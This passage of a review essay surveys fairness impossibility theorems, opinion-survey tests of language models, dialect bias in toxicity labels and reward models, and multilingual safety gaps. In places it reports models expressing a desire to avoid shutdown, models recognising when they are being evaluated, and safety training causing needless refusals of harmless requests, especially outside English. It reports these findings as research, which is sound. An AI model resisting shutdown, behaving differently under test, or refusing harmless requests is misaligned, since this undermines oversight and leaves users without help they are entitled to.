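Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for scores instead of yes-or-no labels. It concerns three fairness conditions: a given score means the same risk in both groups, people who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who won't. All three can hold together only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the prediction is perfect. The two papers, both from fairness research, appeared online about a month apart in autumn 2016. Kleinberg and colleagues cite Chouldechova's paper in the final version of theirs,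 but the two results were independent.

### When principles or people conflict

Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018) brought a different kind of theorem to AI from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. A population might start with 1,000 people whose lives are each worth 100. Adding 1,000 people with lives worth 10 seems no worse, since it harms nobody. Giving all 2,000 people lives worth 60 then seems better, since it raises the total and removes the inequality. Repeating these steps leads to the conclusion that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than the original 1,000 people. Most people reject that conclusion but find it hard to object to any single step.

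The conflict here is between principles that one person may hold, so it concerns value pluralism in the philosophers' sense and does not require disagreement between people. Eckersley concluded that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not maximise one fixed objective. He suggested objectives that leave some outcomes unranked or spread probability over several rankings.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Abhilash Mishra, 2023) examines disagreement between people. Kenneth Arrow's theorem, the most famous result in social choice, is about rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into a single ranking, whatever the individual rankings are. Arrow required that a rule respect unanimous preferences and that its ranking of A and B depend only on how people rank A and B. He proved that the only rules that meet these conditions make one person a dictator.

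Borda count avoids dictatorship by violating the last condition. When the 60 voters in the earlier example pretended to prefer C to B, the collective ranking of A and B reversed, even though no voter had changed their ranking of those two. Arrow's theorem implies that a reward model must violate some condition, and the theorem from 2023 shows which one ordinary RLHF violates.

Mishra concluded that no voting rule is uniquely right for aligning AI. He also used a theorem by Sen to argue that aligning a system with everyone will violate some individual's private ethical preferences. He recommended that developers be required to disclose their voting rules, and that they build systems for particular groups of users instead of for everyone.

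| Result | What conflicts | What would remove the conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kleinberg and colleagues; Chouldechova | Measures of a prediction's fairness to two groups | Equal rates of reoffending, or perfect prediction |
| Eckersley | Principles that one person may hold | Giving up a principle |
| Mishra, using Arrow | Rankings by different people | Enough agreement, or information beyond rankings |

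None of these theorems follows from the others. Better prediction would help with the first conflict but would not affect the other two. In all three, a designer must choose which reasonable demand to give up, but this similarity doesn't connect the theorems logically, even if the later papers cite the earlier ones. Gabriel and Ghazavi put biased risk scores and AI alignment under one heading, "social value misalignment". That fairly describes the moral problem, but a proof about one doesn't apply to the other.

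### Replies and refinements

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule has every desirable property on its list, not that all rules are equally bad. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues (2024) took this more constructive view in the position paper *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, arguing that what social choice researchers know about voting rules can help developers decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. The co-authors include Nathan Lambert, Stuart Russell and Jobst Heitzig, so safety researchers were openly borrowing from social choice by then.

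Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) applied the problem to language models in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. If three equal groups rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because scores always put one answer on top. The paper proves that, under its random model of preferences, cycles become almost certain as the number of possible answers grows. Real preferences are less random, so cycles may be much rarer in practice.

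LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that technical design alone cannot solve alignment, because developers, users and other affected people want different things. He proposes asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what drawbacks, and leaving the answers to institutions that people can challenge. The theorems support his claim about technical design better than his proposal to rely on institutions. A committee that votes also has to combine preferences, so Arrow's theorem applies to it as much as to a reward model. An institution's advantage is that it can give reasons for its choice and later reverse it.

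Developers can sometimes avoid the choice. Arrow's theorem concerns a single collective ranking, so it doesn't constrain a chatbot that adapts to each user or presents several views.

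## Opinion surveys put to language models

Whatever rule a developer uses to combine people's preferences, someone still has to check whose opinions the finished model expresses. Since 2022, researchers from all three communities and some social scientists have done this by asking models questions from opinion surveys. Pollsters have already worded and tested these questions, and thousands of human answers are available for comparison.

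Researchers turn a survey question into a prompt with lettered options and record the probability the model gives each letter. If a company doesn't release these probabilities, researchers can ask the question many times and count the answers. They then compare the resulting distribution over the options with the answers of a country or social group.

The comparison needs a measure of distance. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale that runs down to "not at all". One model always gives the next answer, "a fair amount", and another always answers "not at all". A measure that ignores the order of the options treats both models as equally wrong. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, avoided this by using the Wasserstein distance, which counts how many steps along the scale the answers would have to move for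 the two distributions to match. With N options, the score for a question is

1 − distance / (N − 1).

The first model is one step away out of a possible three and scores 0.67, while the second scores 0.

### Liberals, conservatives and OpenAI's models

Santurkar and colleagues built the OpinionQA dataset from 1,498 questions in 15 Pew Research Center polls of Americans. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and compared the answers with those of the general public and of 60 groups defined by traits such as age, religion and income.

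Each of the 60 groups was closer to the general public than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Models that OpenAI had trained with human feedback were closest to liberal, educated and wealthy people. The table compares one of these, text-davinci-003, with davinci, an earlier model trained without human feedback.

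| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

The newer model's answers were further from everyone's, including liberals', so the common description of this change as a shift towards liberals is misleading. The answers moved less far from liberals than from conservatives. A likely reason, according to Santurkar and colleagues, is that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which exaggerates Democratic opinion.

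Such certainty lowers a model's score considerably. If people's answers split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% across four ordered options, a model that always picks the most popular answer scores 0.67, while one that picks at random scores 0.83. This, rather than a better understanding of Americans, may explain why ada, a small and weak OpenAI model, had the highest score of the nine models with every ideological and income group.

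In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) found strong evidence for this explanation. They gave 43 models questions from the US Census Bureau's annual survey. Many models favoured answer options in particular positions or with particular letters, such as "A". When the researchers corrected for this by shuffling the options, the answers were close to random. The models then seemed to best represent the groups whose own answers were most evenly spread.

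Some of Pew's questions also make little sense for a model. One asks how many of the guns in the respondent's home are kept loaded, and another asks how far respondents trust their spouse with money. A model has no home or spouse, so its answer shows at most what kind of person it is imitating.

### Comparing a model with whole countries

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the approach to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, of which 2,203 come from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model in three ways:

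- **As written.** The answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.
- **With a country named.** The researchers asked how someone from, say, Russia would answer. The answers became more similar to those of the country named.
- **In another language.** The researchers asked in Russian, Chinese or Turkish. This did not bring the answers closer to those of people who speak the language. Asked in Russian, the model still resembled Americans more than Russians.

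The higher average in the second result can hide stereotypes. Durmus and colleagues gave the model a survey question on whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. Among the people surveyed, about 31% of both Americans and Russians had called it unacceptable, and 42% of Russians had called it acceptable. When answering as a Russian, the model put 74% on "unacceptable" and only 0.5% on "acceptable". Its explanation described Russians as holding conservative views and cited Orthodox Christianity.

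Durmus and colleagues measure similarity with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the answer options. Santurkar and colleagues had tried to avoid this weakness, and Durmus worked on both studies. Durmus and colleagues consider the measure replaceable, and it would be useful to know whether the ranking of countries depends on it.

*Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) used a much shorter survey, 24 questions that the social psychologist Geert Hofstede developed to place countries on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Cao and colleagues asked ChatGPT how an average American, Chinese, German, Japanese or Spanish person would answer, and correlated the six resulting scores with Hofstede's.

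| Country | English, "For an average …" | English, "In the … culture setting" | Local language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 0.70 | 0.41 | |
| China | −0.77 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Germany | −0.66 | −0.14 | 0.20 |
| Japan | −0.06 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Spain | 0.26 | −0.06 | 0.32 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT aligns strongly with American culture. But with only six dimensions, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and none of theirs does. The Chinese results are more informative, because a small change to the English wording moved the correlation from −0.77 to 0.32, which is larger than any difference between countries in the second or third column. They also asked ChatGPT about other people's values, so their study tests how well it can describe Americans' values more than whether it answers like an American by default.

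### How strong is the Western tilt?

Social scientists reached a similar conclusion using psychological tests and national surveys. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) found that models' responses to psychological measures and cognitive tasks most resembled those of people from "WEIRD" societies (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). The resemblance declined with a society's distance from these populations (r = −0.70). *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) compared five OpenAI models with nationally representative surveys and found all five closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. For the three newer models, naming a country in the prompt improved the match for 71% to 81% of countries.

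Two early papers often cited for the same point support it less directly. Arora and colleagues tested whether differences between languages follow differences between countries, so their study wasn't designed to find a tilt towards any one country. They found no statistically significant correlation with either survey for any dimension or category of values. Results from their three models were also inconsistent with one another, with correlations between pairs of models of 0.09, −0.31 and 0.05 on religious values.

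In *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 to summarise texts with a clear moral or political position, rather than answer survey questions, and judged whether the summaries changed that position. GPT-3 summarised part of Australia's firearms law as a warning about lost liberties. The researchers linked this to the World Values Survey, in which 69.5% of Americans put freedom above security, compared with 51.2% of Australians. Other examples are less convincing. GPT-3 summarised a passage by the feminist philosopher Simone de Beauvoir as a call to rape, which looks more like a failure to understand French than an American value. The researchers chose texts that they expected to cause conflict and ran each test only three to five times, so the results can't show how common such changes were.

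The better evidence points to a Western tilt, but a model can be closer to Americans than to other groups and still not be similar to them. When Durmus and colleagues asked a model to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of about 1%. Among people surveyed, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy. The model was therefore closest to the Americans, but still 40 percentage points away. Atari and colleagues likewise describe models' answers to psychological measures as an outlier compared with those of human populations.

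The models' leanings also vary by subject. Santurkar and colleagues found that even OpenAI's more liberal models agreed with conservatives on religion. Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), found that when Google's PaLM model was asked about having homosexual neighbours, its answers were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands.

Training on human feedback may influence whose opinions models express, but the evidence is mixed. Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, found that more feedback training led models to express stronger views on gun rights and immigration. The groups closest to OpenAI's models also resembled the mostly young, college-educated contractors described by Ouyang and colleagues. But AI21's feedback-trained model resembled the models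 without such training, and Durmus and colleagues were surprised to find that the amount of feedback training had no strong effect on whose opinions their model resembled. The effect may depend on who gives the feedback and what instructions they receive.

### How the method spread

Most of this work appeared within two years. Johnson et al. and Arora et al. posted their papers in March 2022, and Perez et al. followed in December. Santurkar et al. and Cao et al. posted theirs in March 2023, Durmus et al. in June and Atari et al. in September.

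Cross-cultural NLP researchers followed each other's work closely. Arora and colleagues name the study by Johnson and colleagues as the closest to their own and explain how the two differ. Cao and colleagues cite both studies.

Santurkar and colleagues cite neither, although a year earlier Arora and colleagues had turned survey questions into prompts and compared the answers with human data. The method is therefore a rediscovery by the definition used here, but the findings are not, because they concern groups within one country. Santurkar and colleagues could have got the idea from political scientists they do cite, who had used models to imitate American voters. They also cite a good deal of NLP research on rater disagreement, including the work of Davani, Gordon and Sap, and describe it as a motivation for their study. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) supported three of the six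 researchers.

The omission lasted about three months. Santurkar and colleagues had called for a global equivalent of OpinionQA, and Durmus, by then at Anthropic, led the project that produced one. The paper cites OpinionQA as its inspiration and also cites both of the cross-cultural studies from 2022. Its acknowledgements include Giada Pistilli, who co-wrote the paper on GPT-3's "American accent", Iason Gabriel and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. This is one of the clearest cases of acknowledged borrowing between the communities.

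Perez and colleagues, who came from AI safety, measured political views and also whether models express a desire to avoid being shut down. They found that this too increased with feedback training. They had a language model write the test questions, which gave them a huge number of questions but no human answers to compare with. Hubinger, a co-author, introduced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum with a list that included findings on shutdown, cooperation with other AI systems and a model's awareness of being a language model. An NLP researcher would probably have started with the political findings. Perez and colleagues nevertheless published the paper in the proceedings of ACL, so both audiences could find it.

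### Answers that depend on the question's form

A model's answer may reflect the question more than the model, since changing the wording can reverse a correlation, as it did for ChatGPT and China. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined this problem in the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz of 62 statements with four levels of agreement and no neutral option. Most earlier studies had forced models to choose one of the options, for example by telling them they had to answer.

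Röttger and colleagues found that models gave substantively different answers when they were not forced to choose an option, and that answers also changed with the method of forcing and the paraphrasing of the instructions. The opinions differed again when models could write freely, as they would for a user. The researchers also point out that real users hardly ever ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire. Santurkar and colleagues had already raised the open question of whether survey answers match the opinions models express in free text. They had also noticed that models trained to stay neutral on contentious issues refused only 1% or 2% of their multiple-choice questions.

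Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind claims that a model "aligns" with a culture:

- **Stability.** The result is a property of the model and doesn't depend on how the researcher presents the question.
- **Extrapolability.** A model that matches a culture on some issues will match it on others.
- **Steerability.** A prompt can reliably make the model represent a particular culture.

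Khan and colleagues found that changes in format had large effects, that a model's agreement with a culture on some dimensions poorly predicted agreement on others, and that models responded erratically to instructions to adopt a culture's perspective. They warn that a researcher who runs only a few tests, or reports them selectively, could support almost any conclusion about a model's culture.

Some survey results are still informative despite this. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with different prompts and with the options in a different order, and their main results held. A tilt that several teams find with different surveys, models and measures is also unlikely to come from a single wording. But claims about one model's exact position on a map of cultures are very doubtful, especially if they rest on a single prompt.

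Johnson's thesis tries to fix the survey method. PaLM gave inconsistent answers when she asked how important religion was in its life and then how *un*important it was. Her World Values Benchmark therefore uses many paraphrases of each question, averages the results and corrects for the model's bias toward certain answer words. Averaging makes the measurement more reliable, but it can't show whether the average describes anything a user would encounter.

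### Coherent preferences in larger models

At about the same time, safety researchers reported what looks like the opposite result. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer. The outcomes ranged from small gifts to events that affect many lives. They then tested whether a single scale of value could explain all of a model's choices. On this scale each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and

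P(the model prefers A to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's average is one unit higher and both spreads are 1, the model should choose A about 76% of the time. This is a close relative of the Bradley–Terry formula used to train reward models.

The scale fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Larger models' preferences were also more decisive and contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as the models grow. They found some of these values disturbing. For example, some models valued people's lives differently depending on their country.

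The two results conflict less than their titles suggest, because coherence and stability are different properties. Suppose a model always ranks family above work and work above leisure when a question uses "important", but ranks work first, leisure second and family last when the question uses "priority". Its choices are coherent within each wording but unstable across the two. Mazeika and colleagues mainly measured coherence, while Khan and colleagues mainly measured stability.

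| | *Randomness, Not Representation* | *Utility Engineering* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Does a model reliably match a human culture? | Do a model's choices fit one scale of value? |
| Comparison | With people, and across formats and topics | With the model's own other choices |
| A model with consistent but inhuman values would | fail | pass |

The studies also treat the order of options differently. Models often favour whichever option comes first, so Mazeika and colleagues asked every question in both orders and averaged the answers. If a model chooses A 90% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, the average is 75%. That is a sensible estimate of the preference, but it does not show the 30-point effect of order, which Khan and colleagues would count as instability.

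Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities changed little when they varied the wording, language and labels, which is hard to reconcile with the general claim that models' answers are random. But their method forces a choice between two options, so a model that values all lives equally but leans slightly towards one answer will appear, after many choices, to have a consistent preference. Adding the option "equally good" would help to distinguish a weak leaning from a real priority. The finding that larger models are more coherent seems fairly secure, but the claim that they hold particular values needs to be tested with a neutral option and realistic tasks.

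### Errors that cancel out

A survey result can be perfectly stable and still be misleading if it is an average. In the extreme case, described by Wu and Bodhwani, a model swaps the opinions of two equal groups and still matches the population as a whole. They present this as a mathematical possibility and don't claim that any real model does it.

Errors can cancel even when the groups differ in size. If a model overstates support for a policy by 5 points among 80% of the population and understates it by 20 points among the other 20%, its overall estimate is still exactly right (0.8 × 5 = 0.2 × 20). An accurate average can hide larger errors for smaller groups.

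GlobalOpinionQA can't reveal such errors because it averages everyone within a country. OpinionQA offers a partial check. Santurkar and colleagues took 500 contentious questions and prompted models to answer as a member of one of 22 groups. A model that swapped two groups would get worse when told which group to represent. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, such a model is off by 30 points if it ignores the group and by 60 if it takes the group into account. Nearly all the models improved modestly, so wholesale reversals were probably not typical. But models that had been worse at representing some groups remained so. The test was also generous, because it counted only the best of three kinds of prompt for each question. Models could still have reversed groups on individual questions.

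### What survey and safety researchers could learn from each other

Pollsters have long known about social desirability bias, in which people give answers that make them look good. Safety researchers similarly worry that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model scored well above chance, but not quite as high as people.

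Questions from the World Values Survey should be easy for a model to recognise, since the questionnaire and its results are public. Cao and colleagues could not rule out that ChatGPT's training data included their survey. A model may therefore answer a questionnaire as its developers would want but act differently in ordinary work. Researchers could test this by hiding a survey question in a task. For example, the World Values Survey asks whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce. Researchers could compare a model's answer with its advice to an employer choosing between a citizen and an immigrant with equal qualifications.

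Safety researchers could borrow methods from survey design. Pew tries out its questions in focus groups, runs open-ended pilots to choose the answer options, and tests each survey on 60 people before it goes out. Perez and colleagues had a model write their questions, which is far cheaper, but a question about shutdown can be as badly worded as one about religion. Asking it in positive and negative forms, with the options in random order and a neutral answer available, would show how much of a model's apparent desire to survive comes from the wording.

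One study has combined the two concerns, though for personality rather than values. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models questions from a standard personality test in batches of different sizes. When given more questions at once, models could identify the personality test, and their answers shifted towards socially desirable traits, such as being more outgoing and less anxious. Nobody seems to have done the same with a large international survey of values. Khan and colleagues come closest from the safety side, but they studied the form of the questions, not whether models recognise a test. Their group includes Casper, who led the 2023 survey of RLHF's problems, and Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote the theorem on Borda count.

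### Measurements in 2026

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a multilingual model's moral and civic judgments in several languages with the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The model's answers varied by language, but this variation did not reproduce the differences between countries, and the answers still matched WEIRD countries best. Arora and colleagues had found much the same mismatch between languages and countries four years earlier, with far weaker models.

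A model that matches a country's opinions more closely isn't always better. If most people in a country would deny some of their neighbours equal rights, a model that agrees with them scores higher even though its values are worse. In *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia therefore checked five models' answers both for closeness to WEIRD countries and for conflicts with human rights principles. They presented the study at AIES, so the method has also reached the conferences where fairness researchers publish.

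The most basic challenge to the method now comes from research on people. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore standard questionnaires about their values and asked them what mattered most in concrete situations, such as conflicts within a family. The questionnaires predicted these priorities only weakly, and a person's priorities could reverse from one topic to another. The researchers had selected situations in which values compete, so the gap is probably smaller in everyday life. Still, a model that matches people's questionnaire answers perfectly could give them poor advice if those answers are a weak guide to what they would put first in a real dilemma.

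Yao and colleagues also had models simulate members of these communities. Naming the culture improved the match, but the simulated people varied less than the real ones and resembled some subgroups much more than others. This is a milder, observed version of the problem in Wu and Bodhwani's constructed example.

Other researchers have also started to use surveys to train models. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) turned survey answers into training data after removing 18 of 59 groups of questions because they concerned personal habits or beliefs about the world, such as whether elections are fair. The studies from 2023 did not separate out such questions, so part of what they measured as opinion was not about values.

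Measurements also lag well behind the models. Johnson's benchmark results are for PaLM, a 2022 model, and Agarwal and colleagues ran their main experiments on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, released in 2024. Neither set of results can establish whose opinions the leading models of late 2026 express. If the trend reported in *Utility Engineering* has continued, those models should be more consistent than the ones in the early surveys, but not necessarily more representative.

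## Failures across dialects and languages

A model can also serve people badly because of how they speak or write. NLP researchers documented such failures before RLHF was widely used, and similar ones later appeared in aligned models. Two cases, one about a dialect and one about languages other than English, are a good test of whether the lack of exchange did any harm.

When a known problem returns in later systems, it counts as avoidable only if one community already knew a fix, the fix was available when developers trained those systems, and it worked once somebody tried it on systems of that kind. Even then, better exchange would have made no difference if the developers knew about the problem and did nothing.

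### Toxicity labels and African American English

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that crowd workers had labelled for hate speech and other abuse. It estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely workers were to label it "offensive" in one collection (r = 0.42) or "abusive" in the other (r = 0.35).

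Programs trained on these labels learned the same pattern. Among tweets that workers had considered harmless, one program flagged 46% of those in African American English but only 9% of those in white-aligned English, meaning wording typical of white users. These rates treat the workers' labels as correct, so if workers had wrongly called a harmless tweet offensive, flagging it did not count as an error. The true gap may therefore be larger.

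The same year, *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) reported systematic racial bias in five datasets. Davidson and Weber had helped create one of the two collections that Sap and colleagues criticised. The problem was therefore well established in NLP three years before the InstructGPT paper.

Sap and colleagues also tested a remedy by having workers rate 1,351 tweets and telling some of them a tweet's likely dialect or its author's likely race. Workers without this information judged that tweets in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings. This fell to 33.1% when workers were told the likely dialect and 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's race. The researchers acknowledge that some workers may just have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. They also didn't train a new detector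 on the improved labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether the information leads to a fairer one.

### From detectors to language models

Developers soon also used toxicity labels to make language models less toxic. Xu, Pathak and colleagues applied four such methods to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). Some trained the model further on harmless comments, while others used a second program to steer it away from toxic text. All four reduced toxicity but made the model worse at handling harmless text from minority speakers.

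One measure was perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. One method multiplied GPT-2's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Before any method was applied, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for white-aligned English. At the strongest setting of another method, it was almost 400 times as high. Few developers would use such an extreme setting, but crowd workers also compared the models' continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect, and the quality was consistently lower for African American English.

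Xu and colleagues, again including Sap, traced the damage to the biased labels found in 2019. They added that many toxic comments target minorities, so a program can learn to treat any mention of a minority as toxic. They warned that other ways of controlling a model's output that relied on biased data would probably fail in the same way.

RLHF trains language models using reward models, which score their answers. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used a set of rules to convert the texts into African American English (which they call African American Language) and checked whether the models still scored the better answer higher. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. For example, when someone asked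 in mainstream English where to have a sick dog put down, one model preferred a sympathetic answer that suggested a vet. With the converted texts, it preferred a refusal to help.

The evidence that reward models penalize the dialect itself is weaker. All 17 models scored mainstream texts higher than the versions converted into African American English. But on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no significant difference. The converted texts may have scored lower partly because their wording was stilted, since speakers of the dialect had rated texts produced by some of the same conversion rules at only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Stilted wording could also explain part of the drop in accuracy. However, the human-written texts were mostly social media posts with no prompt, so they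 differ from what a reward model normally scores.

All 17 models also favoured replies in mainstream English to prompts in African American English. Mire and colleagues see this as pressure on speakers to conform, but it isn't clear whether speakers want replies in their dialect. They cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used their dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

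### Did a lack of contact cause the dialect problem?

Mire and colleagues openly build on earlier work on this bias, citing both 2019 papers and the 2021 paper on GPT-2. Sap, their last author, has followed the problem from one type of system to the next. The cause may have changed, though. In 2019 the problem was mainly that raters misjudged the dialect, whereas Mire and colleagues suggest that reward models' training data contain too little African American English.

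The warning had also reached OpenAI by 2022, since the InstructGPT paper cites the 2021 study. Three of the 17 reward models came from the Allen Institute for AI, where two of the researchers behind the 2019 study worked. The accuracy of these three models fell by five, six and seven points, more than the average of four. If contact between researchers were enough to prevent the problem, the institute should have been among the least likely to have it. But three models is a small sample, and the people who built them may never have discussed dialects with those two colleagues.

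The most plausible known fix is to tell raters which dialect they are reading. This was possible in 2019 and costs little, but nobody seems to have tested whether it improves a reward model, and it would not help much if the main problem is a shortage of examples. In 2021, Xu and colleagues described methods for training accurate models on biased data as "still far from perfect".

Better exchange between the fields might still have revealed the bias sooner. Some of the rules Mire and colleagues used to convert texts date from 2022, so companies with their own reward models could have run a similar test about three years earlier.

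### Safety tests outside English

The second case concerns requests that a model should refuse or handle carefully. In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) compared four models in ten widely spoken languages. They took 200 examples from each of 14 areas, including insults, crime, privacy and mental health, and professional translators checked the translations. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the prompts in English and an average of 15.9% in the other nine languages. For the other three models, the average gap ranged from 8 to 27 percentage points.

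ChatGPT also did most of the grading, after a program translated the answers into English. In a check of 1,400 cases, people agreed with its grades 88.5% of the time. Small differences between languages are therefore unreliable, but a gap of 15 points is hard to explain by grading errors alone.

Wang and colleagues also found that telling ChatGPT to think in English before answering in the user's language reduced unsafe answers outside English by 42%. Apparently, ChatGPT could apply much of what it had learned in English to other languages but often did not unless prompted.

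*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers published at NLP conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024. The lead of English-only papers grew from 5 in 2020 to 83 in 2024, though it would have grown with the field even if the proportions had stayed the same. About 28% of the papers were also false hits from the keyword search. It is more telling that about half of the papers on English never named the language they studied, as if findings in English needed no qualification.

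*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies chosen from about 1,500 records. A low-resource language has little text or labelled data available for training, however many people speak it. The review describes the safety gap as persistent and finds that tests translated from English often miss local dangers. In one study it cites, a model answering in Hausa presented toxic local products as safe. Many of the 50 studies tested models that companies have since replaced, so the review is weaker evidence about the newest models.

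### Has the gap closed in current models?

The gap on tests of harmful requests has largely disappeared in some leading models. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from 2025 and 2026 in ten languages. They describe the gap for low-resource languages as "largely closed", with differences within 1% for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In their main experiment, on threats to national security and public safety, models generally gave less harmful content in Korean than in English, but with plainly worded requests this difference was small for closed models and reversed for open ones.

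*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares safety scores in English with a combined score for four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both. The other 12 models dropped by 0.03 on average, and the largest drop was 0.12. Because a quarter of the prompts in the combined score are in English, the drops in the other three languages must be about a third larger, or roughly 0.04 on average and 0.16 for the largest. The perfect scores mean that the test is too easy to show whether the two best models still differ between languages.

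The picture is worse for small open models. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked inside models with 7 to 8 billion parameters instead of grading their answers. They recorded a model's internal state for harmful and harmless prompts in English and took the average difference, r_E. This difference serves as the English refusal signal. They calculated the same difference, r_L, for prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and measured how much of the English signal carried over:

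retained share = (r_L · r_E) / (r_E · r_E).

The share is 100% if harmful prompts in the other language move the model's state as far along the English refusal signal as English prompts do, and zero if they don't move it in that direction. For three of the models, direct translations gave shares below 10% in 11 of 12 model-language combinations, and negative shares in six. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at 27%. Prompts rewritten to suit the local culture gave similar results, so unfamiliar cultural references don't seem to be the main difficulty. But a model that barely understands Twi would also show a weak signal, and the measure doesn't show whether the model would have given a harmful answer.

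*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) graded answers and found a remaining gap in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. But the test was very small, and the highest rate is based on six answers that no speaker of the language had checked.

### Harmless requests

A model that refuses every request in Thai would pass a test of harmful requests and be useless to Thai speakers. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety*, therefore studied harmless questions that sound risky. They compared four open models with versions of the same models whose refusal behaviour they had removed. GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful. Their "safety cost" for a language L is

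Cost_L = P(the version without refusal behaviour gives the more helpful answer).

In most of the models and five non-English languages compared, safety training reduced helpfulness more than it did in English. Refusals explained only part of this, because even when the versions with and without safety training both answered, the safety-trained one often gave less practical information.

Yoon and colleagues write that safety training "consistently" does more damage for users of languages other than English, but Qwen3 showed the opposite pattern. Its version without refusal behaviour won 57.4% of comparisons in English and 47.9% on average in four other languages. The researchers explain that Qwen3's safety training often failed to take effect outside English, so it did less damage there but also gave less protection.

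To check their method, they trained two copies of a smaller Qwen3 model, one with English safety data and one without. The loss of usefulness was again greatest in English (57.9% against 41.6%). This supports the method, but it reproduces the exception rather than the main finding. Nobody has yet shown in such a controlled experiment that safety training reduces a model's usefulness more in other languages than in English.

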